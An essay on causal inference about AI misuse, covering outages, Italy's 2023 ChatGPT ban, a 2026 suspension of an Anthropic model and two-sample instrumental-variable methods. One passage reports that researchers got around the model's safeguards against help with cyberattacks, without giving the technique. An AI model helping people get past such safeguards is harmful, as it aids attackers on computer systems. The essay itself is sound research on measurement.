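AI outages are becoming more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports data from the internet-testing company Ookla on days when complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. Across four major services, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

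### National bans

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month. A ban like this looks like a better instrument than an outage because it lasts longer and neighbouring countries provide a comparison. The timing had no obvious connection to Italian programmers' productivity, and GitHub, the main website for sharing code, records their daily activity.

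At least three papers have analysed the effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first version of their analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within weeks and replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 programmers over a longer period.

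| Analysis | Compared Italy with | Period | Result of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | two working days before and after | software releases down about 50% among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | four working days before and after | no overall change in output; less experienced users produced more |
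| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | eight weeks before, four during, four after | output down 6.4%, and down 15.2% among the newest users |

The second and third analyses differ even on whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt novices. They use different periods, measures of output and definitions of a novice, so both could be right. For example, novices might have worked better for a few days without a distracting chatbot but worse over a month. Still, both analyses use data from the same website and the same ban, so it is worrying that the answer depends so much on the analyst's choices. The 50% drop is the least convincing result, because it concerns a rare event and the other measures of output in that analysis showed no clear change.

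None of the three analyses measured ChatGPT use directly, so they don't show whether the ban reduced AI use. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that an index of Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of the anonymity network Tor rose by roughly a tenth. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference, because their results were similar in the first week, before many people would have adopted one. But the early surge in searches weakens this argument, because it suggests that people may have adopted VPNs sooner.

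The researchers also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available in Italy at the time, while Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues therefore compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supports with projects in languages it doesn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They call these drops similar, and the difference could easily be due to chance, but we would also expect a smaller drop in the first group if some people had switched to Copilot.

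Longer bans may be even weaker instruments. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports more use of ChatGPT in scientific writing in countries that prohibit it, based on a classifier trained on abstracts and ChatGPT-polished versions of them. Scientists in those countries may need more help with English, so the result doesn't prove that prohibition has no effect. This difference in need would also make a simple comparison between countries misleading.

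*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead compared companies within Italy. Shares in companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. A study of harm could similarly compare phishing, which a chatbot can help with, to pickpocketing. That would remove the effect of anything that affected all Italian crime in April 2023, but not the effect of a police campaign against phishing.

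### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

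The dates are precise and public, so an analyst could add this instrument to almost any file of logs or incidents. But it looks weak, because overall AI use may barely have changed when use of Fable 5 fell to zero. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around these safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that other models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but if its report is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model that evening.

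Independence is more plausible because the timing depended on when officials learned of one report, which probably had little to do with how many intrusions criminals were planning that week. Exclusion is doubtful because the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Access to Fable 5 was also a slightly different treatment after 1 July than before 12 June, because the model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

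Suspending everyone left analysts without a comparison group. The order as written would have made a better instrument. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign nationals, analysts could have compared them with Americans over the same days.

### Why one withdrawal is close to one comparison

Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but they all lost access at the same moment. A comparison of harm before and after therefore also reflects anything else that changed in those weeks.

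Let r be the reduced form and Z the assignment in month t, which is now the same for everyone. The recorded rate of harm is:

Harm rate in month t = a + r · Z + u + e

Here a is the rate without access, u is the effect of everything else that raises or lowers harm across the population that month, such as a holiday, a police operation or a newly discovered software flaw, and e is the chance variation from counting a limited number of people. Subtracting the rate in a month without access from the rate in a month with access gives r plus the differences in u and e between the two months. A larger population reduces e but doesn't affect u.

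Suppose that in the invented example u has a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000 across months. The difference between two unrelated months then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 per 1,000. The standard error from e is about 0.03 with 10 million people and about 0.01 with 100 million, so the total uncertainty is about 0.71 either way. That is too large to detect an effect of 1 per 1,000 reliably. Twenty separate withdrawals, each with its own comparison month, would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.16.

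Comparing places helps only if some of them kept access. Other countries kept access during Italy's ban, but Italy was the only country with a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky, as well as Bonabi and colleagues, calculated standard errors that allow for correlation in each person's results over time. These don't account for anything else that affected all Italian programmers that month, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

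One remedy is to repeat the analysis on dates when access did not change. Kreitmeir and Raschky reran theirs as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. They did not find the real ban's pattern in either test. An analyst of the June withdrawal could do the same for every earlier period of equal length to see how often harm changed as much by coincidence.

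Restoring access provides a second comparison. If losing AI caused the drop in output, output should recover when AI returns. In Bonabi and colleagues' data, it recovered to 99.3% of its level before the ban. This check doesn't work for Fable 5 because of the new classifier.

### Staged releases and new safeguards

When a company releases a model to selected organisations first, some have access while others don't, unlike in a general release. Relevance is easy to establish because the company knows who has the model. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners it trusted to defend important systems, and attackers probably target such organisations more than most. Comparing intrusions at partners and non-partners would therefore confuse the effect of the model with the reasons for choosing the partners. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would solve that problem, but the comparison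 would still measure how AI helps defenders rather than attackers, because the organisations with access are potential victims.

General releases and price cuts provide more dates to study, but they affect everyone at once. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) treats them as sudden changes in the supply of AI. It finds robust effects on reviews after new releases, but no robust effects after the two events that combined a release with a price cut. This is odd because a better and cheaper model should increase use more than one that is only better, though two events may be too few to detect an effect.

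Changes to safeguards are attractive instruments because they target the dangerous uses directly. A new classifier might leave overall AI use unchanged but sharply reduce how many people get help with an intrusion. The study would then have to define "AI use" as getting that help, and the company would need to run the new classifier over its old logs to count such requests the same way before and after the change.

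The main problem with using safeguard changes as instruments is their timing. Companies often tighten safeguards after discovering misuse, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If they act when misuse is unusually high, it will tend to fall afterwards even if the safeguard does nothing, and the analyst will wrongly attribute the decline to the safeguard.

### People switch to other models

Switching between AI systems can bias the estimate if the treatment sample is one company's logs, but it does not by itself do so when the sample counts every AI system people might use.

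Suppose an outage at the invented company cuts use of its own system from 60% of people to 10%, but most of those affected switch to a rival, so the share using any AI falls only from 60% to 50%. If AI use adds 2 harms per 1,000 users, harm falls by 0.2 per 1,000 people. Dividing this by the true first stage of 0.1 gives the correct effect of 2, while dividing by the 0.5 drop in the company's logs gives 0.4, a fifth of the true effect.

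A survey or a panel of monitored devices would detect the switching, though people may not admit to using a banned service. Switching has also become easier since the first outage studies. Cheng Qiang, who co-wrote the stock market study, says in Lee's article that large financial institutions now use several AI tools, so one outage needn't shut down the market. An outage in 2026 may therefore change AI use much less than one in 2023 did.

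### Defenders, publicity and other people's access

Changes in access affect defenders as well as attackers. Suppose that in the invented example AI also helps banks' fraud teams, who use it to prevent 0.6 more frauds per 1,000 people. Access then raises harm from 4 to only 4.4 per 1,000, and the estimate is 0.8 instead of 2. If AI helped the teams prevent more than 1 extra fraud per 1,000 people, the estimate would be negative, even though AI still made every complier more dangerous.

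This violates the exclusion restriction, because access affects harm through the banks as well as through the fraudsters' own use. The reduced form is still useful to a government deciding whether to withdraw a model, since it measures the net effect of access on harm across everyone. But dividing it by the first stage does not give the effect of misusers' own AI use on harm, and the result shouldn't be presented that way.

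Publicity can change how much crime is recorded without changing how much occurs. After a high-profile withdrawal, companies may look harder for intrusions and more victims may come forward. If the share of frauds that victims report rose from 40% to 50%, recorded fraud would rise from 4 to 5 per 1,000, which would completely hide the benefit of the withdrawal in the invented example. This problem is less likely with outages that attract little attention, and with outcomes that nobody has to report, such as transactions on a public ledger.

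One person's access to AI can also affect how much harm other people do, which statisticians call interference. If a lottery winner used AI to write a convincing phishing page and shared it with ten losers, fraud would rise among the losers too, and comparing the two groups would understate AI's effect. Competition can make the comparison overstate the effect. If fraudsters with AI reach the easiest victims first, fraudsters without it may commit fewer frauds, so the gap between the groups would exceed the total increase in fraud.

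A change in behaviour can also affect people who never use AI. According to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release compared with similar sites where access to ChatGPT is restricted. People who relied on those answers had fewer new ones, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

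Comparing whole countries or hours avoids much of this, because most sharing and competition then happens within a unit. But there are far fewer countries than people, so the estimate again rests on only a few comparisons.

### Harm that comes later

In Wu's data, releases of trading programs were still low two days after a disruption. Fraud and intrusions can take much longer to carry out and discover. Someone who used Fable 5 on 10 June to plan an intrusion might carry it out during the withdrawal, and the victim might discover it in September. An analyst who compared intrusions by date of discovery would link that harm to the wrong period of access.

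The usual solution is to estimate the effect on harm in each of several later periods and add up the estimates. The total also shows whether an outage prevented harm or only postponed it. Wu did this for four days and found that about 15% fewer accounts released trading programs in total, with an interval from almost no change to a 31% fall. This was less than half the drop on the first day. For crimes that take months, the total would also include months of other influences on crime, which would soon hide the effect of a few hours without a chatbot.

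Temporarily losing access to AI also doesn't undo all of its earlier effects. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A fraudster who has learned to write persuasive messages with AI may likewise manage without it. An outage would then reveal only the part of AI's effect that depends on current access, and could show no effect even if AI had made many fraudsters more skilled.

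### Staggering a safeguard by lottery

An AI company could create a better instrument than any of these by introducing a new safeguard in different regions in random order until every region has it. Spreading 40 regions over eight weekly start dates, for example, would allow many comparisons instead of one, and randomizing the order would ensure that it was unrelated to local crime. Police records would need to include only the region and date of each offence.

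The company would have to accept that some regions got the safeguard up to seven weeks late. This delay would be hard to justify if the safeguard clearly prevented serious harm, but easier if its value were uncertain. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and nobody knows how wide that margin should be. Attackers could switch to another company's model or target victims in a different region, so several companies would have to adopt the safeguard, and the crime records would have to show where the offender was.

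## Why assignment must change AI use equally in both populations

The two-sample method divides the change in harm in one population by the change in AI use in another, so it can give a badly wrong estimate even when the change in access is random and recorded in both datasets. If assignment increases AI use more in the treatment sample than among the people in the crime records, the divisor is too large and the estimate understates the harm AI causes.

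The invented survey and police file did not have this problem because both drew on the same lottery. Suppose instead that the treatment sample is a small trial, where assignment raises AI use from 10% to 60%. The police file covers the general public, where assignment raises AI use only from 60% to 80% because most people already pay for an AI system. Harm in the police file still rises from 4 to 5 per 1,000.

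### The complier-share formula

Zhao and colleagues derive what the estimate converges to in a case like this. The numerator comes from the outcome sample, so it is the reduced form in the population which that sample represents:

Reduced form = complier share in the outcome population × complier effect in the outcome population

The denominator is the first stage in the treatment sample. Without defiers, this is the treatment sample's complier share. Dividing gives:

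Estimate = complier effect in the outcome population × ( complier share in the outcome population ÷ complier share in the treatment sample )

In the example, 20% of the public are compliers. Assigning 1,000 people produces 200 extra users and one extra harm, so the true complier effect is 5 per 1,000. But half of the trial's participants are compliers, so the estimate is too low, at 5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2 per 1,000. If only 10% of participants were compliers, because many controls found their own AI, the estimate would be too high, at 10 per 1,000.

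The trial supplies only a complier share, so AI's effect on the trial's participants does not appear in the formula. The estimate therefore describes the outcome population, even if the trial's participants are volunteers who would never commit fraud.

The level of AI use doesn't matter either. If assignment raised the public's use from 40% to 90%, the estimate would be correct even though the public used far more AI than the trial's participants.

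Because both complier shares are positive, the estimate has the same sign as the true effect and is zero when the true effect is zero. *Mendelian randomization in a multi-ancestry world* (Mason, Zuber and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about genetic studies that combine people of different ancestries. A mismatched first stage may change the size of the estimate, but the outcome data determine whether there is evidence of an effect. An analyst who distrusts a trial's first stage could still report whether AI use raises or lowers harm among compliers.

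This guarantee depends on neither population having defiers. Suppose monitored accounts deter so many people from using AI that assignment lowers the public's AI use by 10 percentage points. If AI use adds 2 harms per 1,000 users, assignment prevents 0.2 harms per 1,000 people. Dividing this effect of −0.2 by the trial's first stage of 0.5 gives −0.4 per 1,000, so AI would appear to prevent harm.

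### What the two populations must have in common

Zhao and colleagues describe AI use as the result of a rule, f, applied to a person's assignment and to the hidden causes of AI use, H:

X = f(Z, H)

H might include how useful a person finds AI. Harm depends on AI use and on its own hidden causes, such as criminal intent, which may be related to H. The instrument must be valid in both populations, and the analyst needs further assumptions to link them.

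**Structural invariance** means that the rule f is the same in both populations. Suppose AI costs $20 a month without assignment and nothing with it, and people use it if it is worth more to them than it costs. Always-takers value it at more than $20, compliers at between $0 and $20, and never-takers at nothing. If the price without assignment is $5 in one population, more people there will already subscribe, and free access will change fewer people's behaviour.

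Refusals can also break structural invariance. The Boston biology trial switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, while members of the public with free access would encounter them and might give up. A difference in model version has a similar effect, since a better model may lead more people to take up a free account. The number of people who need that account also falls if a good rival is free.

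Taking part in a trial can change how assignment affects AI use. Dahabreh, Robertson and Hernán (2022), in *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment*, recommend that researchers consider whether participation affects how closely people follow their assignment. Someone who has to attend 39 laboratory sessions with an AI system open on the laptop will probably use it more than someone who gets a voucher by email.

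It is a separate assumption that **the hidden causes of use have the same distribution in both populations**. Suppose both populations face the same prices and follow the same rule. In the trial, 10% of people value AI at more than $20 and 50% value it at between nothing and $20. Among the public, those shares are 60% and 20%. Structural invariance holds, but the estimate is still 2 per 1,000 instead of 5.

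Skill is a likely source of such differences. At Alibaba, the same offer of access raised AI use about twice as much among the weakest agents as among the strongest. A trial on novices could similarly give the wrong estimate of how much assignment changes AI use among experienced criminals. Dahabreh and colleagues also warn that people may join trials for unrecorded reasons that affect whether they follow their assignment.

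Under **additivity**, assignment changes everyone's use by the same amount, whatever their hidden causes, so the distribution of those causes would not matter. For example, free access might add two hours of use a week for both a student and a programmer. A daily limit that only heavy users reach would violate additivity. **Linearity** is stricter because it also requires each extra unit of assignment to add the same amount of use.

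Additivity doesn't help when people either use AI or don't, because assignment would have to change every person's use by the same whole number. That means either everyone would be a complier or nobody would.

The table shows which assumptions Zhao and colleagues combine to identify each effect. The last column applies when assignment and use are both binary.

| Assumption | Linear use | Additive use | Yes-or-no use |
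|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instrument in both populations | needed | needed | needed |
| Structural invariance | needed | needed | needed |
| Equal distribution of hidden causes of use | no | no | needed |
| Assignment changes everyone's use equally | follows from linearity | needed | no |
| Each unit of use adds the same harm for everyone | needed | needed | no |
| Monotonicity | no | no | needed |
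| Effect identified in the outcome population | common effect | common effect | complier effect |

The assumption that each unit of use adds the same harm for everyone is hard to defend for AI, which may help an unskilled fraudster much more than a skilled one. The last column therefore applies to most questions about AI misuse, and it requires the hidden causes of use to have the same distribution in both populations.

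These conditions are sufficient, but not all are necessary. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimate can be correct even if the rule differs, as long as assignment predicts use equally well in both populations. They call this weaker condition predictive invariance. In the simplest yes-or-no case, it only requires assignment to raise the rate of use by the same amount in both. For example, higher prices could offset greater enthusiasm for AI, but an analyst would need evidence before relying on that.

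### Why the two files cannot test this

The outcome sample doesn't record AI use, so the analyst can't compare its first stage with the treatment sample's. Police records showing 4 and 5 harms per 1,000 people are consistent with either 20% or 50% of the public being compliers. The analyst can check whether the two samples have similar ages and incomes, but people who match on both may still differ in their interest in AI.

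Having several instruments helps only to a limited extent. Kasenally and colleagues' two-sample overidentification test checks whether all the instruments are consistent with a single effect. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of instruments minus one, so the test can't be used with a single yes-or-no assignment, where some effect always fits the data perfectly.

Even with more instruments, the test can miss a large error. In the treatment sample, the smaller lottery prize raises AI use from 10% to 35%, and the full prize raises it to 60%. Suppose that among the public, the rates of use with no prize, the smaller prize and the full prize are 60%, 70% and 80%, and that these groups commit 4, 4.5 and 5 frauds per 1,000 people. Plotted against the treatment sample's rates of use, the fraud rates lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2 per 1,000, so the test finds no problem, although the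 true effect is 5 per 1,000. The test can detect a mismatch only if the mismatch changes some first stages proportionally more than others.

The best remedy is to collect data on AI use in the outcome population. A survey of 100 assigned and 100 unassigned members of the public would estimate their first stage with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 50%, if people answer honestly. The analyst could then use the survey as the treatment sample instead of the trial.

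The survey would have to measure AI use the same way for everyone. Mason and colleagues describe a measurement problem with cotinine, a chemical researchers use to estimate how heavily people smoke. Gene variants that are common in people of African ancestry and rare in Europeans change how the body processes cotinine, so the same amount of smoking can give different readings. Counting tokens could cause a similar problem with AI, because one model may write much longer answers than another to the same requests.

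### How the estimate can have the wrong sign

The guarantee about the sign may fail when use is an amount, such as hours or prompts, and assignment has many levels. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which both populations follow the same curve:

X = Z² + Z + H

H has the same distribution in both populations. Assignment (Z) is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each sample, but its mean is −1 in the treatment sample and 1 in the outcome sample. The curve is U-shaped with its minimum at Z = −0.5, so most of the treatment sample is on the falling side and most of the outcome sample is on the rising side.

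The standard estimator fits a straight line to this curve. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, the covariance of Z with Z² is 2m, so the slope of the line is:

Slope = Cov(Z, Z² + Z) ÷ Var(Z) = 2m + 1

The slope is −1 in the treatment sample and 3 in the outcome sample. The estimate therefore converges to 3 ÷ (−1), or −3, times the true effect. If each unit of use added 2 harms per 1,000 people, the analyst would conclude that it prevented 6.

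A curve might bend this way if assignment were the strictness of an AI safeguard and use were the number of prompts. A slightly stricter safeguard could make people send more prompts as they reword their requests, while a much stricter one could make them give up. The slope would then be positive in a region with lenient safeguards and negative in a region with strict ones.

If all three variables were in one file, fitting a straight line to a curved first stage would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, as long as each unit of use had the same effect on harm. The numerator and denominator would come from the same people, so the error in the slope would affect both equally. With two files, they come from different samples, so the errors may differ and bias the estimate.

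Zhao and colleagues suggest either fitting the curve itself or using only the levels of assignment that occur in both files and weighting people so that each level is equally common in both. Both remedies still require the hidden causes of use to have the same distribution in the two populations, unless use is additive.

A single yes-or-no assignment avoids the problem, since a straight line always fits two averages exactly. But the problem can return when the analyst adjusts for traits such as age, because an ordinary regression typically treats the effect of free access on AI use as the same at every age. If free access affects young people more, and one file contains more young people, the fitted first stage will be wrong for the other file.

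### Simulations and a test on real data

Zhao and colleagues ran simulations with ten yes-or-no instruments and a true effect of 1. In one, some instruments reinforced each other's effect on the treatment, but the fitted first stage left this out. The estimates were almost unbiased when the instruments were correlated in the same way in both samples, but 5% to 8% too high when the correlations had opposite signs.

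The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time with 1,000 people in each sample, but only 56% of the time with 5,000 in each. More data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias, so they missed the true effect more often.

Another simulation is closer to the question of AI use, because people either received the treatment or didn't. The instruments had the same distribution in both samples, but the hidden causes of treatment had twice the variance in the outcome sample. As a result, fewer people in that sample were close enough to the threshold for treatment for the instruments to change their behaviour, and the estimates were 8% to 14% too low. In the worst case, with 1,000 people in the treatment sample and 20,000 in the outcome sample, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 55% of the time. Those sample sizes resemble combining a survey with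 police records. Part of the bias in that case came from the small treatment sample, but the estimates were still about 9% too low with 20,000 people in each sample.

These biases are small compared with the one in the invented example, where the estimate is 60% too low. The simulated populations differed only modestly. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) reports a separate simulation in which most methods had little bias when either the first-stage model was wrong or the populations differed, but more when both were true.

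Zhao and colleagues also used data on 358,928 people in UK Biobank, a British health database, to estimate the effect of body mass index on blood pressure. Because the database records gene variants, body mass index and blood pressure for the same people, they could compare two-sample estimates with an analysis of the complete data. They then changed how common nine gene variants were in one half of the data.

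| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all data | 0.785 | 0.007 |
| Instrumental variables, all data | 0.446 | 0.037 |
| Two samples, random halves | 0.427 | 0.051 |
| Two samples, variants changed in the treatment sample | 0.520 | 0.165 |
| Two samples, variants changed in the outcome sample | 0.650 | 0.198 |

The random split gave nearly the same answer as the complete analysis. The last two estimates are higher, but chance could easily explain the differences, since these analyses used only nine variants instead of 407. The test was easy to pass because both halves came from the same mostly European population, and changing how common a variant is doesn't change how genes affect body weight. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the first stages differ.

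### Reweighting the treatment sample

If the populations differ only in traits recorded in both files, an analyst can correct for the difference. Suppose that in another version of the invented example, free access changes AI use more among people under 30, and the trial recruited too many of them.

| Invented quantity | Under 30 | 30 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the trial | 50% | 50% | 100% |
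| Share of the public | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| First stage at each age, in both populations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 in the trial, 0.35 among the public |
| Reduced form among the public, per 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The unadjusted estimate is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 per 1,000. To make the trial resemble the public, the analyst gives each younger participant a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 1.5. This lowers the first stage to 0.35 and raises the estimate to about 2.9 per 1,000, which is the complier effect among the public.

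Real analyses usually involve many traits, so researchers need a statistical model to calculate the weights. Shu and Tan (2018), in *Improved Methods for Moment Restriction Models with Marginally Incompatible Data Combination*, combine a model that predicts the treatment from the instrument and the traits with a model that predicts which file a person belongs to. Their estimator is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it is correct if either model is correct.

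In Shu and Tan's simulation, the true effect was 0.5, with 5,000 people in the outcome sample and 500 in the treatment sample. Two-sample two-stage least squares had almost no bias when its first-stage model was right, but its estimates averaged 0.19 too high when that model was wrong. Estimates from weighting alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43 even when the weights came from the right model. Shu and Tan's preferred estimator was off by less than 0.06 on average when at least one of the two models was right, and by 0.09 when both were wrong.

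They then reanalysed a study by the economists Currie and Yelowitz on whether American public housing reduces overcrowding. The outcome sample was 279,129 families from the 1990 census, and the treatment sample was 21,718 families from the Current Population Survey. Every family had two children, and the instrument was whether they were a boy and a girl. Housing rules entitled families with a boy and a girl to an extra bedroom, which made public housing more attractive to them.

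The two files differed significantly on all but three of the shared variables, but the adjustment changed the estimate only a little. Public housing reduced the share of overcrowded families by an estimated 16 percentage points with the standard method and 18 points with Shu and Tan's. Their 95% interval was much wider, from 4 to 58 points, compared with 5 to 38 for the standard method.

This approach works only if people with the same assignment and recorded traits are equally likely to use AI in both populations. *Identification and multiply robust estimation of causal effects via instrumental variables* raises a similar concern about assuming that a treatment has the same effect on people with the same recorded traits in two populations. That assumption can fail if the populations differ in an unrecorded trait that changes the effect. Price is probably the easiest difference to handle,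 since an analyst can look up what a subscription cost in each country and month. Refusal rates are harder because companies would have to disclose them. Skill with AI is harder still because police records are unlikely to include it.

### An average effect for the whole outcome population

The complier effect leaves out everyone whose AI use doesn't depend on assignment. *On Semiparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation of Average Treatment Effects through Data Fusion* (Sun and Miao, 2018) shows how to estimate the average effect for the whole outcome population. The method doesn't require monotonicity, but it does require three conditions besides a valid instrument.

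Their version of predictive invariance is that assignment and recorded traits predict AI use equally in both populations:

P(X = 1 | Z, V) is the same in both populations, where V stands for the recorded traits.

This is the same condition that reweighting requires, and it is weaker than structural invariance because it concerns only rates of use, not the reasons behind them. The instrument doesn't even have to be valid in the treatment sample's population. For example, a trial could give its AI group a briefing on fraud, as long as the briefing didn't change how many people used AI.

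Overlap means that every combination of assignment and traits in the outcome population also occurs in the treatment sample's population. A trial that excluded people with criminal convictions would violate overlap if conviction were one of the traits, because it would provide no data for estimating their first stage.

Orthogonality is what turns the complier effect into an average for everyone. Among people with the same recorded traits, let d be the change in a person's chance of using AI that assignment causes, and let τ be the effect of AI use on the harm they do. Both may depend on hidden causes. The reduced form for this group is:

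E(d · τ) = E(d) · E(τ) + Cov(d, τ)

Orthogonality means that the covariance is zero, so people whose use responds more to assignment are neither more nor less affected by AI on average. The first stage is E(d), so dividing the reduced form by it leaves E(τ), the average effect for everyone in the group. The last step is to average this over the traits of the outcome population:

Average effect = E( reduced form given V ÷ first stage given V )

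In the age example, the effect is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2 per 1,000 for people under 30 and 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 per 1,000 for older people. The average for the public is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5 per 1,000. This is higher than the complier effect of 2.9 because AI adds more harm for older people, who are less often compliers.

Orthogonality would fail if intent affected both how much assignment raises AI use and how much harm AI use adds. Suppose half of the people in a group intend fraud, and most of them already use AI, so assignment raises their use by only 30 percentage points. AI use adds 4 harms per 1,000 of them. Assignment raises the other half's use by 70 points, and AI use adds no harm among them. The reduced form is 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6 per 1,000 and the first stage is 0.5, so the estimate is 1.2 per 1,000, while the true average effect is 2 per 1,000.

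Hartwig, Davies and Davey Smith (2026), in *Towards more plausible point-identifying assumptions in two-sample Mendelian randomization*, analyse a very similar condition for genetic studies. They consider it less plausible when the treatment or outcome is binary, as AI use and fraud usually are. Researchers typically model binary variables with curves, where the same push affects some people more than others, depending on how likely they were to act without it. A hidden cause such as intent could therefore easily affect both d and τ. Hartwig and colleagues also stress that their assumptions concern differences between people within a population. Comparability between the two populations is a separate question, so defending orthogonality does not help establish predictive invariance.

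Sun and Miao's preferred estimator is multiply robust. It combines models of assignment, AI use, harm and which of the two files a person is in, and it works if any one of three sets of these models is correct. In simulations with a true effect of 2.75, its average error was at most 0.06 when at least one set was correct, and 0.72 when every model was wrong. When at least one set was correct, simpler estimators that relied on a wrong model were off by as much as 1.2. But multiple robustness protects only against errors in the models. If the public is less likely than the trial's participants to take up AI for reasons that neither file records, the estimate will be wrong even if every model fits its own file perfectly.

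Sun and Miao also applied their method to public housing, using monthly rent as the outcome for families who rented their homes. The standard estimate was that living in public housing raised rent by $372 a month, and the multiply robust estimate was $916. They treat rent as a sign of housing quality and conclude that the benefit is probably larger than the original study found.

That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval for the new estimate runs from $107 to $1,724 and includes the old one. An increase of $916 a month is also hard to believe for housing meant for low-income families.

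## Whose effect is estimated, and whether it holds for people who intend harm

When assignment changes AI use by the same amount in both populations, a two-sample estimate is correct for the compliers in the outcome population. In the invented example, the 2 extra harms per 1,000 are the estimated effect for people in the police file who use AI because they won free access, not for participants in the trial or survey that supplied the first stage.

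Economists and epidemiologists disagree about whether an average over compliers is worth knowing.

### The dispute over complier effects

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines that the World Bank wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The instrument is whether the government has designated a city as an infrastructure zone, which makes a station more likely. The estimate is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. This is not the average for all cities, or even for all designated cities, so it may be of little use to a government deciding where to build.

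Deaton objects that nobody defines the group in advance, not that the group is narrow. Analysts choose an instrument because it is valid, and that choice determines whose effects they average. A lottery for free AI accounts, for example, would measure the effect on people who want AI but won't pay $20 a month for it, a group that few people who worry about AI misuse would have chosen to study first.

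Defenders of the complier effect sometimes compare it to the result of a drug trial that enrolled only men, which is useful even though it leaves out half the population. Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, reply that doctors know which of their patients are men, but nobody can list the compliers. Applying the result to everyone would require assuming that the effect is similar for everyone, but analysts usually settle for the complier effect because they doubt that assumption. They also note that the complier effect doesn't extend naturally to treatments that vary over time. AI use can vary in this way, since someone might use AI for a week, give up after a refusal and come back when a new model is released.

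*Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) is a reply to an earlier version of Deaton's paper. Imbens accepts that the complier effect is often not what researchers set out to estimate, but argues that the data can't credibly support a broader estimate. If men in poor health never served in Vietnam, whatever their draft number, the data contain no evidence of how service would have affected their earnings, so any estimate for them has to rest on an assumption. Some decisions also depend on the complier effect. A government that wanted to compensate men whom the draft had forced to serve would need this effect, while one planning a universal draft would need the effect on everyone.

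*Instruments for Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2006) summarises a third option, which Robins and Greenland proposed in 1996. Researchers should also report the highest and lowest effects that the data allow, because nobody can verify the assumptions that produce a single estimate for the whole population. A wide range shows policymakers how much their decision depends on prior beliefs.

Imbens supports reporting such ranges, but not on their own. In one of his examples, a drug could change survival in the whole population by anything from −25 to +25 percentage points. That range is compatible with the drug lowering survival among compliers by 12.5 points or raising it by the same amount, and a regulator would want to know which.

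Swanson and Hernán show how much modest assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. In a trial that encouraged doctors to give flu vaccinations, the data were consistent with vaccinating everyone having any effect from a 24-percentage-point fall in hospitalisation to a 64-point rise. Swanson and Hernán then assumed that there were no defiers, that at most 10% of never-takers would go to hospital if vaccinated, and that at most 10% of always-takers would if unvaccinated. This narrowed the range to between a 7-point fall and a 2-point rise. The complier estimate was a 12-point fall, so if these assumptions are right, it overstates the benefit of vaccinating everyone.

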